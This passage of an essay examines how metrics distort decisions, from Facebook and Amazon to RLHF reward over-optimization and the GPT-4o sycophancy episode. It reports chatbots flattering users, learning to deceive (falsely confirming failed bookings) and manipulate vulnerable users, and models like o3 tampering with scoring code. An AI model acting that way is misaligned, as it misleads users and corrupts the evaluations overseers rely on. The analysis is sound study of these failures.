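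According to the memo, Zuckerberg doubted that Facebook could apply the change broadly but was open to testing it. Stepanov added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the "meaningful social interactions" metric Facebook had adopted in 2018.

The form of this condition matters more than its tone. Let H be the amount of harm that a change prevents and L the amount of MSI that it costs. A company that weighed one against the other would choose a value v for each unit of harm prevented, measured in MSI, and launch the change if

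v × H > L

Zuckerberg's condition, as Stepanov reported it, was instead

L < limit

H does not appear in it. A change that would prevent ten times as much harm as another would still have to stay within the same limit. So although the sentence uses the word "tradeoff", it allows none beyond the limit. Grandinetti's alleged instruction at Amazon has the same form, with a limit of zero. Every guardrail metric works this way, which is sensible when the guardrail protects users, but here it protected engagement from a safety measure.

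Stepanov's sentence summarizes what someone else said, though, and it does not define "material". Zuckerberg may have had a rough idea of the harm and considered it too small to justify a large loss in MSI. MSI was also meant to measure a benefit to users, so a fall could have meant that friends were talking to each other less. But staff had been warning since 2018 that the metric rewarded divisive posts, so limiting how far it could fall protected interactions on those posts as well as friendly ones.

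Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, called the memo a perfect example of growth being at odds with safety, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. Facebook denied that it puts profit ahead of safety, and pointed to $13 billion of investment and more than 40,000 people working to keep users safe. This does not refute Boland's point, because a company can spend heavily on safety and still refuse measures that would lower engagement.

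### Did the numbers hide anything?

In all three records, the people in charge seem to have known what they were choosing. Lindsay and Grandinetti allegedly read a memo stating that customers signed up for Prime without knowing it. The FTC also alleges that Lindsay told designers who asked about the misleading pages that Amazon was "okay" with the situation because people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. This is an ethical judgment, even if a bad one. Zuckerberg heard the proposal about reshares from the person whose job was to explain the harm. Volichenko's team had argued for the youngest teenagers in particular.

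Ethical fading therefore describes these executives poorly, and Porter's account fits them better. They could cite the metrics in a meeting as a reason for refusing, without having to defend the harm itself. Because of the metrics, staff at Amazon also had to ask whether the company would accept losing sign-ups, while nobody needed permission to go on enrolling people by mistake.

Numbers may still hide an ethical choice from the people making it. These disputes reached senior executives because somebody had noticed a harm and objected. But a large platform runs tens of thousands of tests a year, and when an analyst drops an idea because one number is red, there may be no memo or meeting for a court to examine later. Even if this kind of self-deception were common, it would leave very little evidence, which is why nobody has shown that it is common.

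Lawsuits and leaks also give a biased selection of what companies do. Facebook complained in 2021 that critics were "cherry-picking selective quotes" (MPR News, *People or profit?*, 2021), and Amazon's lawyer used the same term in court (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*). Companies do sometimes accept lower engagement. Facebook expected its 2018 overhaul of the News Feed to reduce time spent, and Instagram eventually made Take a Break the default. When a manager accepts such a drop without objecting, nobody has a reason to sue. Three disputes can show how a metric can shield a decision from scrutiny, but not how often this happens.

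Measurement also exposed these harms. Amazon knew about accidental subscribers because it had surveyed them, and one of Volichenko's first tasks at Instagram was to count how many teenagers used the reminder. EPIC, a privacy organization, notes that the states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications. The FTC likewise used Amazon's records, and would have had much less to quote if Amazon had not surveyed its customers. Godoy and Catchpole report in *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over ‘duping’ Prime members* that Amazon accused the FTC of misinterpreting its efforts to understand customers.

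This objection is largely correct, but it also describes an incentive to measure less or show the results to fewer people. Mosseri testified that after a former employee leaked internal research in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive work on teenagers to a single team and restricted access to it. Fogu acknowledged that a slide for Instagram's leadership in 2023 no longer included a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, violence and other harmful content as adults. Fogu later said that the figure appeared on another slide.

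Volichenko also testified that Instagram staff routinely marked documents as confidential legal communications if they did not want the public to see them, and the FTC accused Amazon of a similar practice. Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong, and Mosseri denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information. If companies do respond to lawsuits by hiding or avoiding research, more harms will go unmeasured.

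Decisions made without numbers can conceal values just as well. CBS News describes a December 2020 memo in which a Facebook researcher wrote that senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, made the final decision on whether prominent posts broke the company's rules. The researcher wrote that Facebook routinely made exceptions for powerful people, and claimed that in early 2020 it removed "repeat offender" labels from popular conservative commentators because its policy and public relations teams feared a backlash. The public learned about these choices only from a leak, even though no dashboard had disguised them as measurements.

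Porter's history also helps explain why people wanted numerical rules. A rule that applies to everyone makes it harder for an official to favor friends or give in to whoever complains loudest. If Facebook had written down how large a fall in MSI counted as "material", an employee could have asked why a limit of, say, 1% should block a change that would prevent so much harm. The employee has nothing definite to challenge when an executive rejects the same proposal on instinct.

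## When a product metric trains the product

Companies now use ratings from users to train AI systems such as chatbots. The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly to raise its score and repeats this many thousands of times, so the metric changes the product without anyone approving each change. Ben Gomes understood that a rising query count could mean worse search results, and he could raise the problem in an email. The algorithm lacks the background knowledge needed to detect such a problem.

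Training also searches far more options than a product team does. A team may test a few hundred ideas a year, and it drops many untested ideas that would obviously annoy people. A designer who has to raise recipe views still understands that the app exists to help people cook, even if nobody has written that down. The algorithm receives only the number, so it moves the model toward any behavior that scores well, including behavior no designer would have proposed.

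### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
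3. The chatbot writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The last two steps then repeat, usually without anyone rating the new answers.

Developers typically fit the reward model by assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, 73% of people would be expected to choose it. The score predicts which answer people would pick, which is itself only a proxy for what would help them.

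Because reward models make mistakes, developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. With the standard penalty, the best possible result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × e^(λr)

where p is the answer's original probability, r is its score, and λ is the optimization pressure.

Suppose a chatbot gives dull answers 60% of the time, helpful ones 39.9% of the time, and flattering ones 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their real value to users is 0, 1 and −2.

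| Pressure (λ) | Helpful answers | Flattering answers | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 1.5% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 85.9% | 11.8% | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 49.6% | 50.2% | 1.50 | −0.51 |
| 8 | 11.8% | 88.2% | 1.88 | −1.65 |

At first, training mostly replaces dull answers with helpful ones, which benefits users, but later it replaces helpful answers with flattering ones. The average score rises throughout, so developers who watch only the score see steady progress. Reading the original answers would have given them little warning, because a sample of 300 would probably have included no flattering ones.

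### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

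OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

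A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as feedback has less than 40% of the weight. If feedback starts at 15% and each of three changes adds 10 points, any one or two of the changes still leave the honest answer ahead. All three bring feedback to 45%, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI tests such adjustments separately before combining them, so only its checks on the finished model could have caught the problem.

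Those checks mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to every new model before its release said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had been studying problems related to sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

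Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

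The previous version had this problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding.

### Why the A/B test agreed with the training

OpenAI made two mistakes. It trained the model on a mix of signals that rewarded flattery, and then released it despite a warning from testers. If OpenAI had taken that warning seriously, it would have kept the update from the public even with the flawed training. Correcting only the training would have left the release process unable to detect the next fault of this kind.

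The A/B test was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same during the test. The test could show that users liked the answers, but not that the answers were good for them. The testers' impressions were more informative because they did not depend on user ratings.

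Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a more definite reason to hold back the update than its account suggests. A sycophancy test that its rival Anthropic had developed in 2022 might have settled the argument.

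The complaints do not prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user. People who complain online are not a random sample, and many users may have enjoyed the flattery. But each rating covers only one answer, and praise that is pleasant at first can become irritating within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

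An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. If a test has 10,000 users in each group and an update raises that share from 0.07% to 0.10%, the group with the update would have 10 such users and the other group would have seven. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. In April 2025, OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

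### The usage numbers

The thumbs-up data was part of a broader reliance on what users liked. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT asked them to make millions of times a day, according to *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025). Versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. OpenAI's internal dashboards also showed a large rise in daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

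Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe. The rise in use did not show whether they were right, because people also return to a chatbot that writes better emails, an improvement that science tests would not measure.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use was not always a good sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The result does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. But if success were measured by use, these people would be among the product's greatest successes.

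### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

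OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also said OpenAI paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. Returning does show this for many users, but GPT-4o had also been a success by that measure.

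GPT-5, released that month, was less agreeable, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer. In an October comparison by the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, it was better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. According to OpenAI, a further update that month led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

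Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Altman wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it", according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The Journal also quotes OpenAI as saying that it balances user feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence.

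OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, and some of them protested strongly. Their attachment could mean that the model had helped them or that it had made them dependent. A long-term satisfaction score would count both as success. OpenAI's plan to give such scores more weight would therefore address irritation that builds up over time, but not dependence. OpenAI also reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

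State governments then began to investigate how OpenAI's metrics had influenced its models. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded records on June 12 about subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Eight states sued on October 14, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's own account of April 2025 supports the claim that user approval made the model more agreeable, but the company says this was an accident.

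### A measurement of over-optimization

Researchers had measured the underlying problem, *reward-model over-optimization*, before ChatGPT existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how the real quality of a model's answers changes as training raises its score. Paying people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgments. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the large reward model.

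The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. Simple formulas described the reference score well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The gain in the reference score was

d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning

d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection

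Best-of-n selection generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without further training. In both formulas, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being useful.

With made-up values of α = 1.2 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning produces the largest gain, about 3.0, at a distance of 7.4. The gain falls to zero at a distance of 20, and beyond that the answers are worse than before training. Whatever the values of α and β, the gain reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

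Larger reward models and more comparisons let the reference score rise further before it fell. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not raise the reference score at any given distance from that model.

The reference was a model, so the results are limited evidence of how far the proxy departed from people's judgments. If the proxy and the reference both overrated long or confident answers, for instance, neither score would show it, and real quality could peak before the reference score did. The exact curves may also not apply to current systems, which use several reward signals and are far more capable. But GPT-4o shows that a deployed product can still have the same kind of failure.

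### Training on users' approval

The April update changed several things at once, so OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested that effect directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in situations such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking.

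The chatbots learned to get good ratings in harmful ways, such as telling users that a hotel booking had succeeded when it had failed. A user who rates the conversation right away doesn't yet know that the booking failed. In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from the conversation and manipulated them, while behaving well with almost everyone else.

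This would be very hard to find in an A/B test. If manipulation raises approval by 20 points among 2% of users, average approval rises by 0.4 points, which appears on the dashboard as a small improvement. Someone who reads a random sample of conversations will mostly see good ones. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy often missed the behavior too. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

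The users in these experiments were simulated, and their vulnerability was easy to recognize from what they wrote. Real people may reveal less, and companies combine feedback with other signals. The experiments therefore show that training on approval alone can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does in products.

### Reward hacking in recent models

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Sycophancy is one example, but reward hacking is easier to demonstrate in programming, where the designers' intention is usually clearer.

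METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or 30%. In some attempts, the model tampered with the code that timed its program instead of making the program faster. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see their scoring code.

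*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and a model could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Both studies used situations in which cheating was unusually easy or rewarding, so their rates do not apply to everyday use. They also tested finished models, so they cannot show which part of the training produced the cheating.

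In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a stranger habit to its source. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The word was especially common in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times as high as in other responses.

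A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style unintentionally caused the model to mention goblins and gremlins more often. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without either word. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because developers reused some of the model's answers as examples.

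In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

Mentions of goblins do little harm and are easy to count. A reward signal that slightly favored flattery or false confidence could make those spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not find them.

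### When limited optimization helps

An imperfect proxy can still improve a system if developers don't optimize for it too strongly, as the table of dull, helpful and flattering answers illustrates. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

Their main result concerns an AI system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes, not on how it achieves them. They show that if the system is capable enough, maximizing the objective leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others. The amount of information required is especially large when no single outcome is likely to be achievable, because the designers then have to specify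 many alternatives.

The second result, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. It uses the same rule as the table, with λ as the optimization pressure. However little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy and level of pressure at which the system does better than it could with no information. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible strategies and outcomes, and that some strategies that look equally good without information can in fact be better than others.

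A short calculation explains why light pressure can help. When λ is very small, the change in average real value is approximately

λ × (the covariance of score and real value among the original answers)

In the example, this covariance is +0.24, so a little training improves the answers. If 20% of the original answers had been flattering, 20% helpful and 60% dull, the covariance would be −0.48, and even a little training would make the answers worse. The theorem guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that thumbs-up ratings or any other particular metric is useful.

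The theorem also doesn't specify how much optimization pressure is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could find the point where the reference score peaked because they had that score at every stage, but developers of real products don't have one. This is why Maier and colleagues think general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimization. The theorem's standard for success is also low, since the system only has to beat the best strategy that uses no information. For an untrained robot, that strategy might be to fall over and lie still.

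### How far the comparison with companies goes

A company that chooses products by a metric is also selecting for a high score. Its A/B tests, like a reward model, can favor something that people like but that is bad for them. But a product team usually optimizes much less strongly. Shipping the best of 100 ideas is best-of-n selection with n = 100, which corresponds to a distance of 1.9 on the scale that Gao and colleagues used. Choosing the best of 10,000 ideas would raise that only to 2.9. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each round of training starts from the results of the last. A team that built every new idea on the last one that raised the metric could come closer to this.

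People inside a company can also notice that something is wrong, as Gomes did with queries and Instagram's well-being team did with a reminder that few teenagers used. No such objection can arise within the training process, but people still decide whether to release the model. In April 2025 some of them objected and OpenAI overruled them, so people's ability to object protects users only when a company is willing to act on objections.

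The pessimistic theorem is less relevant to companies because they can replace a metric when it stops working. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers specify the objective once, in advance, and suggest updating it continually as one way to reduce the danger. Google's search team, for example, no longer had a reason to pursue queries once Google stopped using them as a metric. AI developers can change their reward signals too, but that does not undo what a model has already learned. GPT-5.5 already had its goblin habit when OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins.

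Developers can examine an incentive more directly in training than in a company, though. OpenAI could compare how its reward signal scored an answer with a goblin and one without, thousands of times if necessary. Google has no comparable way to find out what its search team would have built in 2019 with a different target.

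## What protects a decision from its metrics

A company can limit in advance how much weight it gives any single metric in a decision. The safeguards below suit different kinds of failure: regressional (choosing what the metric overrates), extremal (moving outside the range where the metric tracked the goal), causal (raising the metric without advancing the goal) and adversarial (another party exploiting the metric).

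| Safeguard | Failures it mainly treats | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail metrics | Causal, if the damage appears in another metric | Larger tests, or good changes blocked by chance |
| Several dissimilar proxies | Regressional and causal | Results that are harder to read |
| Metrics kept out of team targets | Adversarial | Less trust and slower feedback |
| Regular replacement of metrics | Extremal and adversarial | No long record to compare against |
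| Process control | Causal and adversarial | Time, and managers who accept bad news |
| People who can block a release | Any, if somebody notices | Delay and personal bias |
| Legal limits on design | Any, once the harm is known | Slow and blunt rules |

None of these replaces long holdouts or surveys of users. They matter most in the months before such evidence arrives.

### Guardrails and their error rates

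The recipe app judged its test on one metric and two guardrails. Many companies use more of both, and every addition changes the chance of a wrong decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out Spotify's full rule, under which a team should ship a change only if:

- at least one success metric (a metric the change is meant to improve) rises significantly
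- the data rule out a loss larger than the allowed margin on every guardrail
- no metric gets significantly worse
- the test passes checks of its own validity, such as whether the two groups have the intended sizes

If a team has five unrelated success metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, a change that does nothing has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of appearing to improve at least one of them. Spotify's rule divides the 5% by the number of success metrics, so each metric's chance is 1%, and the chance of at least one false positive drops to 4.9%.

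Guardrails need no such correction, because a change has to pass all of them, so each new one makes a wrong release less likely. But each also gives a good change another chance to fail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing any one guardrail, it has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten unrelated ones. The remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of missing a good change, here 20%, by 11, for the ten guardrails plus the success test. Each test must then have a 98.2% chance of passing a good change, which takes about 2.3 times as many users. A company without that many users must use fewer guardrails or wider margins.

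Someone has to choose the margin used in these calculations. The recipe app's team allowed the two-week cancellation rate to rise by up to 0.15 percentage points, or 1,500 extra cancellations among a million subscribers. With 100,000 users in each group, a change with no effect on cancellations would pass about 92% of the time. With a margin of 0.05 points, it would pass only about 20% of the time, and getting back to 92% would take nine times as many users. Statistics can be used to calculate this trade-off, but the team has to decide how many subscribers it is willing to risk losing so that it can release harmless changes quickly.

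Choosing the type of test also involves a value judgment. In Spotify's example, podcast listening is a guardrail, so the team must show before release that it has not fallen too far. The share of users who experience a crash is a *deterioration metric*, which blocks a release only if there is evidence that it has got worse. When the data are too noisy to tell, a guardrail stops the release and a deterioration metric allows it. Suppose the recipe app tests a new feature and ten teenagers using it report skipping meals, compared with seven on the old version. That difference could easily be chance, so a deterioration metric would allow the feature, while a guardrail with a narrow margin would hold it back until the team had more data. Choosing between them means deciding whether the company or the teenagers should bear the risk while the evidence is weak.

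Teams can also start to treat a margin as an amount of harm they are free to use up. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of rules that capped the working hours of airline crews. Airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may have ended up working more than before. In the recipe app, the row of suggested dishes seemed to raise cancellations by 0.03 points, well within the limit of 0.15. Ten such releases would add 0.3 points, twice the limit, even though each had passed its own test. To measure the total, the team would need a holdout group that received none of the releases.

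Guardrails stop releases, and they account for at least some of the 42% of Spotify experiments that teams rolled back. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that their corrections keep the two error rates below the chosen levels. But the proof applies only to the metrics a company has picked, so a change can pass every guardrail and still cause harm that nobody measures.

### Adding, hiding and replacing metrics

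A second proxy can show that a change raised the first one without improving the outcome they both stand for. A bigger like button raises likes, but it probably won't raise the number of days people listen to music. Schultzberg therefore advises teams to use several proxies that differ from each other, since it is hard to inflate one without hurting the rest.

Averaging dissimilar proxies also reduces regressional failure. Suppose the gap between each proxy and cooking varies as much as the true effects on cooking do, and the tests are large enough that noise is negligible. With one proxy, a measured gain of 1.0% implies an expected true gain of 0.5%. If the team averages four proxies with uncorrelated gaps, the variance of the gap falls to a quarter, and the expected gain rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8%. But if each pair of gaps has a correlation of 0.8, the expected gain is only 0.54%. The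 gaps for recipe views, searches and minutes in the app might be that correlated, because someone who can't find anything to cook raises all three metrics.

Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected goal can help. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, art counts for nothing, so recording the hours spent on art would remove some of the pressure to cut it. However, extra metrics are useless if people can exploit them all in the same way, as when a school adds exams in more subjects but students can cheat on those too.

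Metrics are also harder to game when people don't know what they are. Manheim compares secret metrics to an exam, where students know the subject but not the questions. Secrecy works only if people understand the goal, and it becomes less effective as they work out what earns rewards. It therefore suits metrics that a company uses once and then changes. Managers whose own reviews depend on the results have a reason to leak the metrics.

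Schultzberg recommends openness about *lifetime value* models, which forecast what each user will be worth. Product teams should know what goes into the forecast and track each ingredient separately, so that a rise in likes alone makes them suspicious. Openness helps keep a team from fooling itself, but secrecy helps against people who would exploit the formula on purpose. A company could get some of both benefits by showing teams the metrics they work with and keeping a few others secret as a check, with nobody's pay tied to them. OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test had no such independent check.

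Manheim also considers giving metrics random weights, or choosing among them after people have done the work. Both make gaming less rewarding, but people may consider them unfair. Choosing afterwards is especially risky in an A/B test, because a team that looks through ten unrelated metrics for an improvement has a 40% chance of finding a false one at the 5% significance level. The method is safer for deciding bonuses than releases. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to a third party with no stake in it.

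Metrics also become less useful over time, so Manheim recommends setting a date to review each one and naming events that should trigger an earlier review. A participant in an online discussion of Cedric Chin's Commoncog essay *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* argues that every metric eventually stops helping with decisions, because it has stopped improving, never responded to the team's work, or got worse for reasons the team couldn't control. The participant therefore recommends that companies regularly retire metrics and introduce new ones.

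Replacing a metric once it stops yielding useful gains makes more sense for targets than for guardrails. A team that has already achieved the useful gains on a target may start pushing it into a range where it no longer tracks the goal, and a new target removes the reason to continue. But the company loses its long-term comparisons and has to discover the new metric's flaws from scratch. Guardrails remain useful after they stop improving, since a crash rate that has been flat for years still shows when a release breaks something.

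### Making real improvement easier

In an essay quoted in a Changelog post of the same title, Chin complains that Goodhart's law describes a problem without offering a solution. Chin prefers an older idea from industrial quality control, that people under pressure to reach a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. If the recipe app's team must reach five recipe views per user, it can help people find better recipes, split each recipe across three pages, or count every page refresh as a view. Managers should make it easier to improve the system than to distort it or the data. In a Hacker News thread, *Goodhart's law isn't as useful as you might think* (yagizdegirmenci, 2024), Chin credits W. Edwards Deming, Donald Wheeler and Brian Joiner with the ideas behind the essay.

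Chin's main example is Amazon, which distinguishes output metrics, such as sales, from *controllable input metrics*, which a team can change directly and which managers believe will improve the outputs. Former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr describe the practice in *Working Backwards* (2021). To improve its selection, Amazon first counted new product pages, but teams added pages for products that few people wanted, and sales did not rise as expected. Amazon then counted how often customers viewed the pages, and later the share of views in which the product was in stock. It settled on the share in which the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping. Each revision removed a way to raise the number without helping customers. Managers who use this method expect causal failures and revise the metric to correct them, rather than assuming that their first choice is right.

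Process control also requires managers to distinguish real changes from routine variation. The usual chart sets limits above and below the average, each at a distance of 2.66 times the typical week-to-week change. If weekly orders average 10,000 and typically change by 300, the limits are about 9,200 and 10,800. A manager looks for a cause when a week falls outside the limits and otherwise mostly leaves the process alone. A participant in the Hacker News thread imagines a company that rewards programmers for lines of code, so they add useless ones. The count jumps above its limit, which gives managers a reason to investigate, and anyone who reads the new code will find the useless lines.

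One of Chin's readers objected that Amazon seemed to judge "by feel" whether an input drives an output, and so might mistake correlation for causation. Chin, who had once had the same reaction, replied that Amazon does work roughly that way for some questions, although its managers would reject the description. They rely on knowing their customers well, and they can push an input for a few weeks to see whether the output changes.

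That is much weaker evidence than an A/B test. In the example above, if an input raised orders by 3%, about 97% of weeks would still fall inside the limits. A few weeks of data would also miss most of an effect like Pandora's, which took a year to develop. Chin's answer is more convincing for decisions that a company can't test on random groups of users, such as where to build a warehouse.

Another critic in the same thread wrote that the solution boils down to "just do it right". This is a little unfair, because revising an input metric whenever the output metric doesn't respond to it is a specific procedure. But it depends on people admitting that a metric was badly chosen. The Commoncog participant who wanted to retire old metrics also said that many people use metrics to show that they are doing a good job. They will not volunteer to replace a metric that makes them look successful.

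The blog essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* proposes the reverse of Amazon's method. Managers should specify the output they want and the resources available, then let the team decide how to produce it. The essay argues that neither output nor resources, as measures, are subject to Goodhart's law, and that people often subvert a metric to get around the damage a micromanaging boss does. Its author admits that the argument works only "in a purist kind of way".

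Amazon Prime is a counterexample, because its number of subscribers was an output that the sign-up page could raise by enrolling people who did not know they were joining. Prime is also a reason not to rely on Amazon as a model, since skill at improving inputs does not help customers if the company rewards the wrong output. The case for process control in software rests mainly on stories from companies that also succeeded for many other reasons.

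### People who can stop a release

A person can notice a harm that nobody thought to measure. Gomes could see why more searches might mean worse results, and OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about a model whose numbers looked good. Manheim calls human ratings "soft metrics" and gives the example of programmers who rate each other's work. Unlike a simple count of output, their ratings won't reward a colleague for writing sloppy code quickly. But the ratings take time, and people can flatter their colleagues or try to look busy.

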